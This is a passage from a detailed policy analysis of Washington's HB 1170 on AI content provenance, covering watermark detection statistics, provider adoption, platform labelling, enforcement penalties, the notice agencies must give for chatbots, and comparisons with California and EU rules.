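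| 39 | About 7,600 | 1.9% |
| 41 | About 310 | 10% |
| 44 | Fewer than 1 | 53% |

Raising the threshold from 41 to 44 nearly eliminates false alarms but means missing more than half of the damaged pictures. The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. A newspaper accused of publishing a fake would want very few false alarms, while a platform looking for synthetic pictures to review might accept more. Under the act, the provider chooses the threshold.

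Tracing pictures to individual users makes false matches much more likely. Suppose Heron's maker gave each of a million users a different string and compared every picture with all of them at a threshold of 41. Each unmarked picture would have a million chances to match, and on the coin-toss model roughly one in four unmarked pictures would match some user's string. The act only requires data about the provider's system, so a single string is enough to comply.

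### When real pictures don't behave like coin tosses

This calculation assumes that a neural network's errors on real photographs are independent and evenly split, which they may not be. Gowal and colleagues call simulated figures of this kind misleading and measure false alarms on large sets of pictures instead. *WARP* puts the minimum at 10 million pictures to test a rate of one in a million. To expect ten false alarms at the 41-match threshold, a tester would need about 32 million unmarked pictures.

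The rule a watermark detector uses to declare a match can matter more than its neural network. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a provenance technology company, tested 25 image, seven audio and seven video configurations of openly available watermarks. The standard detector in one popular family, TrustMark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. The researchers recommend that a verifier check for the specific string it expects, and they require enough matching bits to keep the theoretical chance of a false match at or below one in a million.

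Of the 900 real pictures in the earlier example, a classifier that is right nine times in ten wrongly flags 90. At TrustMark's measured rates, the standard detector would wrongly flag between 53 and 138. A careless matching rule can therefore make a watermark no more reliable than judging by appearance. Under the coin-toss model, the 41-match rule would almost certainly flag none of the 900.

Marks survive much ordinary handling, but none survives everything. In a combined test of altered image copies, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that a watermark, a fingerprint or both identified 69%. They also found that some watermark bits changed between two common families of computer chip, because the two convert colours slightly differently. Adding a watermark also altered one open fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their earlier entry, so a provider that combines the two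 methods should probably register the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

### What the largest providers embed

By late 2026 the largest providers were well ahead of the rest, and two of them had opened their detection tools to everyone.

| Provider | Marks | Can the public read them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA records and SynthID on images; SynthID on supported audio | Yes, through OpenAI's checking page and Google's detector |
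| Google | SynthID on images, video and audio; C2PA records from a growing number of tools | Yes, through Google's detector and C2PA software |
| Microsoft | C2PA records on Bing Image Creator pictures, as of a 2025 audit | Yes, through C2PA software |
| Meta | Visible and invisible watermarks; labels compatible with C2PA | The visible ones; Google's detector doesn't list Meta |
| ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) | SynthID, with adoption planned for 2026 | Not on the list for Google's detector in October |

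OpenAI has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it announced SynthID watermarks in May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service, and at the end of July for audio. The company says it uses both because a C2PA record holds more information and a watermark is more likely to survive. OpenAI's checking page accepts images, audio and PDFs, but recognises only material from OpenAI's own tools. If it finds nothing, it draws no conclusion about where the file came from.

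Google had put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. The public could already check images for the mark in the Gemini app, a feature Google announced in November 2025 in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a separate website for checking marks to everyone, according to Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

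A shared detector is a change from the separate company tools that the House bill envisaged, but the Google site can't recognise output from most generators. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the site also bars bulk queries, and that it deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

There is less evidence for the other companies. Microsoft's entry comes from an outside audit, and Meta's from a survey of the research, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025). Beebom Gadgets (2026) reported in May that ElevenLabs would adopt SynthID during the year, but Simons's list doesn't include the company, so it isn't clear whether the public can yet check its voices for the watermark.

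Midjourney and the AI company xAI aren't on the list either. Google said in 2023 that Midjourney would add metadata identifying its pictures as AI-generated. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok put a small visible logo on its pictures, which alone would be a weak way to meet the act's durability requirement. Both companies may rely on the safe harbour by adopting C2PA before February 2027.

### How many generators mark their output

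The best count of the wider market comes from *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), which examined pictures from 50 image generators. It found a machine-readable mark in the output of 19 of them (38%) and a visible disclosure of deepfakes in only nine (18%). Of the ten companies that both build a model and run the product, almost all used some machine-readable mark, but only two used a visible one.

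The low total came largely from services built on another company's model. The researchers often couldn't find Stability AI's or Black Forest Labs' marks in pictures from other companies' products that used their models. Washington's act is also least clear about who must do the marking for these products.

The audit counts products rather than images, so it is a poor guide to how much of the synthetic material in circulation is marked. One Google product may produce more images in a day than some of the 50 services do in a year. The audit may also undercount private watermarks, which outsiders can't read. It dates from March 2025, before OpenAI adopted SynthID and before the new marking rules in California and Europe began to apply. A repeat today would probably find more marks, though perhaps not in the small services, many of which would fall below Washington's threshold.

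### What happens after posting

A hidden mark helps a casual viewer only if the website showing the picture reads it and displays a label. Washington's act doesn't require websites to do either. Tests in late 2025 found that the major platforms mostly didn't, even though several had promised to.

The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA records, and posted it on eight social platforms in October 2025. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers have to look for it. A test of one video can't show how often platforms label AI-generated videos. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them.

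The two results are consistent with a failure somewhere between the file and the screen, but they don't show where it happened. A platform may have discarded the record, kept it without reading it, or read it and decided not to show a label. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a stronger watermark would fix only the first.

In July 2026 TikTok said it was joining C2PA's steering committee and planning an in-app guide to AI content, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Joining the committee doesn't itself mean that more videos are labeled, and repeating the 2025 tests would be better evidence of progress.

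Google is instead building checks into software that people already use. In May 2026 it announced that Search and Chrome would read both SynthID and C2PA records, and Android phone users can circle an image to check it, according to Beebom Gadgets. Viewers then don't have to rely on the platform's own labels. But they still have to suspect an image before they check it, and they are least likely to suspect the most convincing fakes.

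### What labels do to belief

When people do see a label, they tend to believe the content less. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label tested reduced belief in the post's claim. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, so a label may make people doubt a post without stopping it from spreading.

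Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered the headlines' perceived accuracy whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the labeled headlines without human help. The study didn't test photographs, but it suggests that a provider that marks everything its system produces may make people doubt accurate content too.

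The effect on unlabelled content is closer to what the bill's opponents feared. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and left others without one. Participants judged the false headlines without a warning to be more accurate than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. They apparently took the missing warning as a sign that the story had passed a check. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and in some cases reversed.

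Viewers can reasonably draw some reassurance from a missing label, but it is a mistake to draw too much. Suppose a feed contains 100 realistic pictures, 50 of them synthetic, and the platform labels 30% of the synthetic ones. Of the 85 unlabelled pictures, 35 are synthetic, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic is 41%, compared with 50% for the whole feed. A user who assumes that the platform labels 95% of synthetic pictures would put that chance at about 5%, roughly an eighth of the true figure. The error comes entirely from overestimating how many synthetic pictures the platform labels.

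### The dispute over technical feasibility

The experiments on headlines make the House opponents' warning about "a false sense of security" more plausible, but they suggest it would come from people trusting unlabelled content, not from the removal of watermarks. People can be reassured by a missing label only if they know that a labelling system exists. Washington's act creates no visible labels, so most viewers may never learn that a picture could have contained a mark. The false sense of security would then mainly affect people who get a negative result from a detection tool.

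Careful wording can reduce the danger for them. OpenAI is right to give no verdict when it finds no mark, although some users will surely read "no signal detected" as "real". The headline study suggests marking authentic material too, so that a picture with no mark stands out as unverified. C2PA cameras can do this, but the act doesn't cover it because it applies only to what AI systems create or materially alter.

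The same opponents told the House committee that companies were moving away from watermarking because there was no reliable way to make permanent marks across different kinds of content, according to the Washington State Legislature. They were right that no mark is permanent, but that objection has less force against the enacted law, which doesn't require permanent marks. The largest companies, at least, were moving toward watermarking. Within months of the law's signing, OpenAI had added SynthID to its images and audio, and Apple was preparing to adopt it.

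Supporters' claim in February 2026 that developers already had the necessary tools was only partly true. The bill then still required a free detection tool, and although Google already let people check images in its Gemini app, OpenAI hadn't yet released its public checking page. The claim is largely true of the big companies when applied to the duty that was enacted. OpenAI, for example, had been attaching C2PA records to images for two years.

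This is less certain for a small company with a popular generator. C2PA's specification is free to use and, according to the C2PA explainer, organisations of any size can adopt it, but a small provider still needs a certificate that reading software will accept if it wants its records to count as trusted. Free watermarking software exists for images, audio and video, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some of it has no licence or prohibits commercial use, and that few video watermarks have openly licensed models. For a small provider, adding a reliable watermark to video would be a much larger project than attaching signed records to pictures, so an argument that marking isn't "commercially and technically reasonable" would have the best chance with video watermarks.

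## Enforcement, and the separate duty on government agencies

Only Washington's attorney general can enforce the marking duty. Someone fooled by an unmarked picture can't sue its maker under the act, and neither can a rival company that paid to mark its own content. Section 4 gives the attorney general powers and remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act. It also voids waivers, including any in a company's terms of service.

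The attorney general can sue in the name of the state or as "parens patriae", a legal term for a government acting on behalf of its residents.

The Senate environment committee's draft ruled out any private right of action for violations. The enacted section 4(3) is narrower and only stops people other than the attorney general from suing under the Consumer Protection Act "pursuant to this section". Summit Law Group's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* concludes that the act gives no private right of action, which is surely correct for a simple failure to mark. But a false promise about marks could still lead to a private suit. Suppose the maker of a hypothetical chatbot, Heron, falsely advertises that every picture carries a hidden mark, and a news agency subscribes for that reason. The agency could bring an ordinary consumer protection claim based on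 the advertisement, but without the help that section 4 gives the attorney general.

### What the attorney general has to prove

In *Hangman Ridge v. Safeco* (1986), the state supreme court held that a private plaintiff must prove five things under the Consumer Protection Act: (1) an unfair or deceptive act, (2) in trade or commerce, (3) that affects the public interest, (4) an injury to the plaintiff's business or property, and (5) that the act caused the injury. The attorney general doesn't have to prove injury or causation. A violation of HB 1170 satisfies the other three, because section 4(2) declares that a violation is an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce and that the practices the bill covers vitally affect the public interest.

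Lawyers call this a "per se" violation, meaning that breaking a particular statute is enough by itself to establish an unfair or deceptive act. *State Consumer Protection Law* lists it as one of three ways to establish such an act in Washington. Another is to show that a practice could deceive a substantial part of the public. That would be difficult to show for an unmarked cartoon on a birthday card, but under HB 1170 the attorney general doesn't have to.

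Section 4(2) also removes a defence. Under the Consumer Protection Act, courts are not to prohibit practices that are "reasonable in relation to the development and preservation of business", but under HB 1170 a violation is not reasonable in that sense. Heron's maker therefore couldn't admit a violation and defend it as a reasonable business practice. It could still deny the violation, because the duty to include provenance data applies only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable".

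The attorney general would still have to prove that the company is a covered provider, that its system created or materially altered the content, and that the provenance data was missing or inadequate. The act doesn't specify who must prove that marking was reasonable. Since reasonableness is part of the duty, the attorney general would probably have to prove it, under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". A company that claims an exemption, such as the one for video games, would probably have to prove that it qualifies.

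Several of these points depend on unclear wording. A company facing a large penalty might ask the court to read that wording in its favour, as courts do with criminal statutes. The state supreme court refused to read the Consumer Protection Act that way in *Johnston v. Beneficial Management* (1975), because that act doesn't impose criminal penalties. HB 1170 doesn't either, so the same reasoning should apply.

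### What a court can order

Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW* sets out the remedies. A court can issue an injunction, which in Heron's case would be an order to start marking its pictures. It can also order a company to return money or property and to pay the state's legal costs. Refunds would seldom matter here, because most users got the picture they asked for and many paid nothing. The chapter also allows legal papers to be served outside the state, which is useful because many AI companies are based in California.

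*RCW 19.86.140*, last amended in 2024, sets a maximum civil penalty of $7,500 for each violation involving an unfair or deceptive act. The maximum was $2,000 from 1970 until 2021, when the Legislature raised it at the request of the attorney general's office, according to that office. Bob Ferguson, who signed HB 1170 as governor, was attorney general at the time.

A company that disobeys an injunction can owe up to $125,000 more. An enhanced penalty of $5,000 applies to unlawful practices that target or affect people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. A general failure to mark images would not obviously qualify, since it affects everyone alike. The chapter's heaviest penalties, up to three times the unlawful gain, are for monopolies and price-fixing, and don't apply to violations of HB 1170. Section 4 also calls a violation an "unfair method of competition", but that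 phrase belongs to the general ban, which has a maximum penalty of $7,500.

The attorney general must report to the Legislature every five years on whether these amounts deter violations. The next report is due by 1 December 2027, ten months after the marking duty begins.

### Counting violations

Neither HB 1170 nor the penalty statute defines what counts as one violation of the marking duty. Suppose a faulty update stops Heron from adding provenance data for ten days, during which 20,000 people in Washington make 100,000 pictures with it.

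| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each unmarked file | 100,000 | $750 million |
| Each affected user | 20,000 | $150 million |
| Each day of the fault | 10 | $75,000 |
| The system as a whole | 1 | $7,500 |

The act's wording favours treating each unmarked file as a separate violation, because section 2(1) requires provenance data in "any" video, image or audio content that the system creates or materially alters. Heron's maker would argue that the Consumer Protection Act prohibits "acts or practices", and that one faulty update is a single act. That argument is weaker if the company knew about the fault and didn't fix it.

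The table shows maximums, and a judge can order much less. In a 2019 case, a King County judge found that the cable company Comcast had violated the Consumer Protection Act more than 445,000 times, and ordered it to pay $9.1 million in penalties. That was about $20 per violation, when the maximum was $2,000. At $20 a file, Heron's maker would owe $2 million. A court could well do the same under HB 1170, counting every file but setting a low penalty for each. The act doesn't require that, though, so a company negotiating a settlement would have to take the larger figures seriously.

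### The $100,000 figure

Some documents about the bill give a maximum penalty of $100,000 per covered provider. The enacted law contains no such limit.

The $100,000 figure comes from the Senate environment committee's draft of February 2026, which set a penalty of up to that amount for a provider that "violates the terms of any injunction". The wording closely follows the sentence in the Consumer Protection Act that now sets the $125,000 penalty, so the drafters probably adapted it. The draft had no penalty for a first violation, so a provider that left its pictures unmarked would have owed one only if it disobeyed a court order to stop.

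Legislative staff left out the injunction when they summarised the draft. Their effect statement described "a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per covered provider", which reads like a penalty for breaking the law itself. The Ways and Means Committee then deleted the penalty sentence and put enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act, but the new effect statement still included the figure. The Senate's final bill report presents the figure as a ceiling on fines, in the same paragraph that assigns enforcement to the Consumer Protection Act. The final House report describes the enforcement rules correctly and doesn't mention $100,000.

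A company that cited the Senate report to argue for a cap would probably lose, because the statute contains no cap for a court to interpret. The mistake matters most for a company budgeting for the risk. If each file counts separately, the penalty for Heron's ten-day fault would pass $100,000 with the fourteenth picture.

### No period to correct a violation

The attorney general can sue without warning. Earlier versions of the bill differed on this point, and the House rejected an amendment that would have given companies 45 days to fix a violation before a suit. Heron's maker could therefore owe penalties for its faulty update even if it fixed the fault within hours of discovering it.

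In practice, the attorney general's office may well contact a company before suing. The Consumer Protection Act allows an "assurance of discontinuance", a court-approved promise to stop a practice that doesn't count as an admission. A company can settle early this way, but only if the attorney general agrees.

A cure period is easiest to justify for an accident of this kind, which the company has every reason to fix. It is harder to justify for a company that never installed marks, because a guaranteed warning would let it put off complying until the attorney general noticed.

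### Investigative powers and the cost of enforcement

The company would hold much of the evidence in a case under HB 1170. Outsiders can see that a picture has no readable mark, but they usually can't see how many people use the system each month or what the company's own watermark tests found. The Consumer Protection Act lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and oral testimony. Without that power, the attorney general might have to sue a company to find out whether the law covers it.

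The environment committee's draft lacked this power because it had no link to the Consumer Protection Act. Nick Fielden of the Attorney General's Office raised the problem at the Ways and Means Committee's hearing on 27 February 2026. According to the Washington State Legislature, the office expected higher enforcement costs, with no private right of action, unless the Legislature restored the investigative tools and cost recovery from earlier drafts. Without private suits, the office would have to bring every case itself. The committee restored both provisions when it put the Consumer Protection Act back into the text.

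The available cost estimate is for the House's second substitute. Citizen Portal's *Committee hears bill to require provenance tools, disclosures for certain generative AI* (2026), a machine-written account of the January hearing, reports that committee staff put the cost of enforcement at between $66,000 and $311,000 for fiscal year 2028. For the following year they expected it to cost at least $130,000 and at most $623,000. The higher figures assumed widespread non-compliance and intensive early enforcement. The first year's figures are about half the next year's, probably because that version would have taken effect on 1 January 2028, midway through the state's fiscal year.

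These numbers are only a rough guide to the enacted law, which takes effect eleven months earlier and has no detection tool requirement for the office to enforce. Even the highest figure would pay for only a few lawyers and investigators, so the office would probably bring few cases and choose them carefully. The act appropriates no money.

Representatives may have approved the Senate's changes, including a new duty for every public agency that runs a chatbot, without an official estimate of what they would cost. BillTrack50's *WA HB1170* lists final fiscal notes, the official estimates of a bill's cost to government, for three House versions but only a "partial" one for the Ways and Means amendment. That note is dated 12 March 2026, the day after the House's last vote.

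### The notice that agencies must give

Section 6 applies to a government agency that "makes available an artificial intelligence system intended to interact with consumers". The agency must tell each consumer, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. The notice must be clear, conspicuously posted and in plain language, and it must not use a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they didn't mean to make. The agency must give the notice even if a reasonable person would already know they were dealing with an AI system.

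People must be able to detect this notice without software, unlike a covered provider's hidden mark. The requirement also covers text and applies regardless of the number of users, so a city's chatbot needs a notice even if it only gives written answers about parking permits.

The notice duty applies only to agency AI that interacts with people. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a guide from a non-profit that advises Washington's local governments, reports that some cities use chatbots to answer public inquiries and others use predictive analytics to manage traffic. The chatbots need a notice, but software that adjusts traffic lights doesn't, because it doesn't interact with anybody in the relevant sense. A clerk who sends an email drafted with AI is probably outside the section too, because the resident is dealing with the clerk.

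Most of the wording matches a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). Both laws contain the rule about obvious cases and let an agency provide the notice through a hyperlink to a separate web page. The hyperlink option makes compliance easy but can conflict with the requirement that the notice be conspicuous. If the link reads "Terms of use", almost nobody will see the notice, and the agency would have a poor argument that it had disclosed anything "clearly". A link that reads "You are chatting with an AI system" avoids this problem because the link text itself gives the notice.

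Texas requires a notice that is "clear and conspicuous", and Washington added the word "posted". That addition makes the rule harder to apply when an AI assistant answers an agency's telephone, because the caller cannot see a posted notice. A spoken notice at the start of the call would give the caller the same information, and a court would probably accept it.

### Missing definitions and no named enforcer

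The Texas law also has definitions that Washington's section lacks. Washington's section 6(4) refers to section 1 for the meaning of "artificial intelligence system", but section 1 defines only "artificial intelligence", as the use of machine learning and related technologies for tasks normally associated with human intelligence or perception. Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) defines the full term as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, decisions or recommendations.

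The sensible fix is to read "artificial intelligence system" as any system that uses artificial intelligence as section 1 defines it. A telephone menu that uses machine learning to recognise spoken words would then need a notice, but one that works by pressing numbers would not. The speech menu would be covered because section 1 lists speech processing among its examples, although few callers would mistake it for a person. An agency could argue that a speech menu isn't a "system" in the intended sense, and nothing in the act settles the question.

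Section 6 also doesn't define "government agency", "consumer" or "dark pattern". Texas excludes public universities and certain hospital districts from its rule, but Washington's act does not, so a state university with an admissions chatbot should assume it needs a notice. A builder who asks a county chatbot about permits for an office block may not be a "consumer" in the usual sense, but an agency can avoid that question by showing the notice to everyone.

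The act also doesn't name anyone to enforce section 6. Section 4 lets the attorney general enforce only the new chapter in Title 19, but section 6's agency notice is in Title 42. The final House report describes enforcement only for the provenance duties. In Texas, the attorney general enforces the agency notice requirement and the rest of its chapter, after giving the offender 60 days to correct a violation.

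A Washington agency that ignores the duty therefore faces no penalty under the act. A resident might ask a court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a legal duty, but few people would go to that expense over a missing line on a website. Most agencies will probably comply anyway, because the duty is easy to meet and public bodies generally want to avoid being caught breaking state law.

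State agencies already have some help. In *March 2026 Privacy Points*, Ruckle (2026), the state's chief privacy officer, called the duty "a surprise addition" to the bill and announced training on it. Her office has since held a webinar and put the slides online (Ruckle, 2026, *April 2026 Privacy Points*). Her summary of the requirements repeats the act's wording almost exactly, so it doesn't settle what the undefined terms mean. MRSC has told local governments about the February 2027 date and promised more information.

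### The cities' objection and the case for the notice

The duty first appeared in the environment committee's text on 24 February, after the House had finished its hearings. On 6 March, two days after the Senate passed the bill, the Association of Washington Cities' *Action needed* (2026) urged cities to ask their representatives to reject the Senate's version because it "results in an unfunded mandate". The House accepted that version five days later.

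The description is accurate, since the act gives cities a duty but no money. The association's appeal doesn't say how much the duty will cost them. A small city with one chatbot may only need to ask the supplier to add a sentence above the text box. A large city would first have to find every system that interacts with the public, including those in its phone lines and in apps that outside companies run for it. The missing definition makes that search harder because staff can't be sure what to look for. The cities' complaint would have been stronger if it had asked the Legislature to fix the definition.

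Another Washington statute, RCW 43.135.060, bars the Legislature from making local governments provide new programs or more service unless it reimburses them. It probably wouldn't help the cities here, because adding a notice to a chatbot they already run is hard to describe as a new program.

The case for the notice is that people act on what an agency tells them. Suppose a county chatbot tells a tenant that the deadline to appeal a housing aid decision is 30 days when it is only ten. A tenant who thinks the answer came from a county employee has little reason to check it, but a notice that it came from a machine may prompt them to look up the deadline or ask to speak to somebody. MRSC lists inaccuracy and invented answers among the drawbacks of AI for local governments, and recommends being open about AI projects to build public trust.

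Requiring disclosure even in obvious cases will produce some pointless notices, such as one on a chatbot called CityBot with a picture of a robot. But it saves agencies from judging what a reasonable person would realise, and it protects residents who wouldn't realise they were using a chatbot, including people who are new to chatbots or are reading in a second language. These benefits justify the requirement, since adding a line of text takes little effort on most websites.

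## How the law compares with California and European Union rules

Most companies that HB 1170 covers already have to mark their output elsewhere. Marking laws in California and the European Union began to apply on 2 August 2026. California then rewrote its law on 30 September 2026, so earlier comparisons are out of date.

### California's act and its 2026 rewrite

SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), was the model for the original HB 1170. Both bills set a threshold of 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and had much the same rules on a free detection tool, an optional visible label, a compulsory hidden mark and licensing.

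AB 853, a 2025 amendment, delayed the start of California's act from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other kinds of company, according to a summary by CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation. Governor Gavin Newsom announced a stronger version, SB 1000, on 30 September in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). SB 1000 took effect the same day, so the original duties on providers applied for only about eight weeks.

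SB 1000 removed the user threshold, so a student whose free image generator has 300 users now has the same duties as Google. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a covered provider is anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

California no longer requires providers to offer a visible label. Its legislators found that visible and hidden information can conflict, which damages trust. Washington's Senate had dropped the visible label from HB 1170 seven months earlier.

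The law keeps the free tool but renames it a "disclosure verification tool". As in the original HB 1170, the tool must accept uploaded files and links, and other software must be able to call it directly. It must not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly consented. A provider may send users to another organisation's tool if that tool meets the same requirements, can read the provider's marks and is easy to reach from the provider's product.

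The hidden mark must contain the same facts as in the original HB 1170, such as the provider's name and the system's version. SB 1000 added a requirement to indicate whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with widely recognised industry standards. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible.

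California's licensing rules changed too, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A provider must tell each licensee about its obligations. If the provider knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider must inform the attorney general. Providers don't have to monitor their licensees, and they have some reason not to, since the duty to act depends on what they know.

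The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue.

### Platforms, model-hosting sites and cameras

California also regulates the websites where people see AI content. AB 853 created these duties, which were due to start on 1 January 2027, and AB 2713 revised them before that date. AB 2713 became law on the same day as SB 1000. The duties apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines that exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months.

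The text of AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) requires such a platform to check content for provenance data and clearly tell users when the data identifies the content as AI-generated or substantially altered by AI. The platform must name the system responsible, if there is one, and let users inspect the underlying record. It also must not knowingly strip the data from files, as far as technically feasible. In effect, California has moved labelling from the generator to the platform.

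These duties cover only data that follows or works with widely adopted specifications. If Heron's maker relied on a private watermark that no common standard supports, a platform could ignore it. A C2PA record would qualify, so the kind of metadata that Washington's safe harbour accepts becomes more useful than it has been on sites that delete it.

Washington's law places no duty on platforms, but the state's residents may benefit from the duty California imposes. A social network might find it simpler to preserve and display the records for all its American users than to handle files from the two states differently. Neither state's law requires it to do so for people in Washington.

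Two other California duties have no equivalent in HB 1170. Sites that offer AI models for download may not distribute systems that break the marking rules, and makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed hidden marks by default, according to *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The hosting rule starts in January 2027 and the device rule in January 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The status of downloadable models in Washington is unclear. The device rule will put hidden marks on authentic photographs, which neither Washington's law nor Europe's marking rule does.

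### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European rules divide duties between "providers", who develop AI systems or put their own name on them, and "deployers", who use them professionally. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. This duty applies however many users a provider has.

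Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, as well as some AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. If a newspaper in Paris used the picture of a Seattle ferry with AI-generated smoke, it would have to disclose the alteration. A passenger who posted it for fun would not have to, because the act doesn't count personal, non-professional use as deployment.

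The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the marking rule to give older systems more time to comply. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026, while newer systems had to comply from 2 August. The rule now applies to all of these systems.

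The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, is meant to help companies comply with EU rules. One part covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labels by deployers, who can use an optional EU icon. Companies that sign the code can demonstrate compliance more simply, and regulators will focus on whether they follow it. Washington's safe harbour is less demanding, because a company can satisfy the durability duty just by using a common technical standard.

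By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' part, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, xAI or ElevenLabs. Those three may still be complying with the law, but they would have to demonstrate it in some other way.

The chairs of the European working group on marking wrote that California's law "played an instrumental role" in shaping the code and that the two sets of rules are aligned. Their statement appears in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from Senator Josh Becker, the California law's author, so some of it may be courtesy. But it suggests that companies can design one marking system for both California and the European Union.

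Article 50(2) requires a mark showing that AI made or manipulated the content, but its wording doesn't require the mark to identify the AI system. A generic "AI-generated" tag could therefore be enough in Europe but not in Washington.

### The three laws side by side

| | Washington, from 1 February 2027 | California, as of December 2026 | European Union, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Makers of consumer systems with over 1,000,000 monthly users | Makers of any publicly accessible generative system | Providers of generative systems, whatever their size |
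| Media | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| What to embed | Data that lets a user assess whether the provider's system made or altered the content | Provider, system and version, time and date, identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | A machine-readable mark of AI generation or manipulation |
| Limit on the duty | What is commercially and technically reasonable | What is technically feasible | What is technically feasible, taking cost into account |
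| Detection tool | Not expressly required | Free public tool, which another organisation may run | Output must be detectable; the voluntary code has commitments on detection |
| Visible label | None | None from the generator; platforms must inform users from January 2027 | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some text |
| Platform duties | None | Detect, display and preserve provenance data from January 2027 | None in Article 50 |
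| Maximum penalty | $7,500 per violation, with no definition of one violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The figures for European fines come from *AI Act update*, a guide by FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion would be €60 million.

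California requires more of providers than Washington does, but its penalties could be much smaller. California counts violations by the day, so the ten-day fault that left 100,000 of Heron's pictures unmarked would bring a penalty of $50,000. In Washington, the penalty could reach $750 million if a court counted each file. Even a full year without marks would cost about $1.8 million in California. Watermarking 50 million pictures a day could cost about the same, so complying could save a company nothing beyond legal costs and damage to its reputation. A prosecutor could argue that a missing mark and a missing tool are separate violations each day, but the total would still be small for a large company.

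### A provider that already complies in California

Suppose Heron's maker meets every California requirement. Each picture Heron makes has a C2PA record containing the required facts and a watermark that can be used to recover the record if somebody deletes it from the file. A free checking page reads both.

Marking the content Heron creates as California requires also satisfies Washington's duty to include provenance data. California allows exceptions only where marking isn't technically feasible, and a mark that isn't feasible could hardly be "technically reasonable", which is Washington's test. Heron's checking page lets users assess whether Heron was responsible for the content. The marks also meet Washington's durability duty, because California's standard is higher and the C2PA record qualifies for Washington's safe harbour.

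Complying with both laws is more difficult for altered content. California defines a "minor modification" as any edit on its list, such as a crop or a change of colour, whatever the effect on the picture. Washington excludes a listed edit only if it doesn't significantly change the perceived content or meaning. If a user asks Heron to turn the clear water in a photograph of a river brown, California requires no mark because this is a change of colour. In Washington, the edit changes both the data and what the picture seems to show, so Heron's maker probably has to mark it. A company that copied California's list into its software could therefore break Washington's law without noticing. Marking every edited picture would avoid the problem.

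The other difference is that California exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029, while Washington has no such exemption. A company that falsely claims California's exemption faces a $50,000 penalty. The maker of a synthetic voice for people who have lost their speech could be exempt in California but covered in Washington, though few such products are likely to have over a million monthly users.

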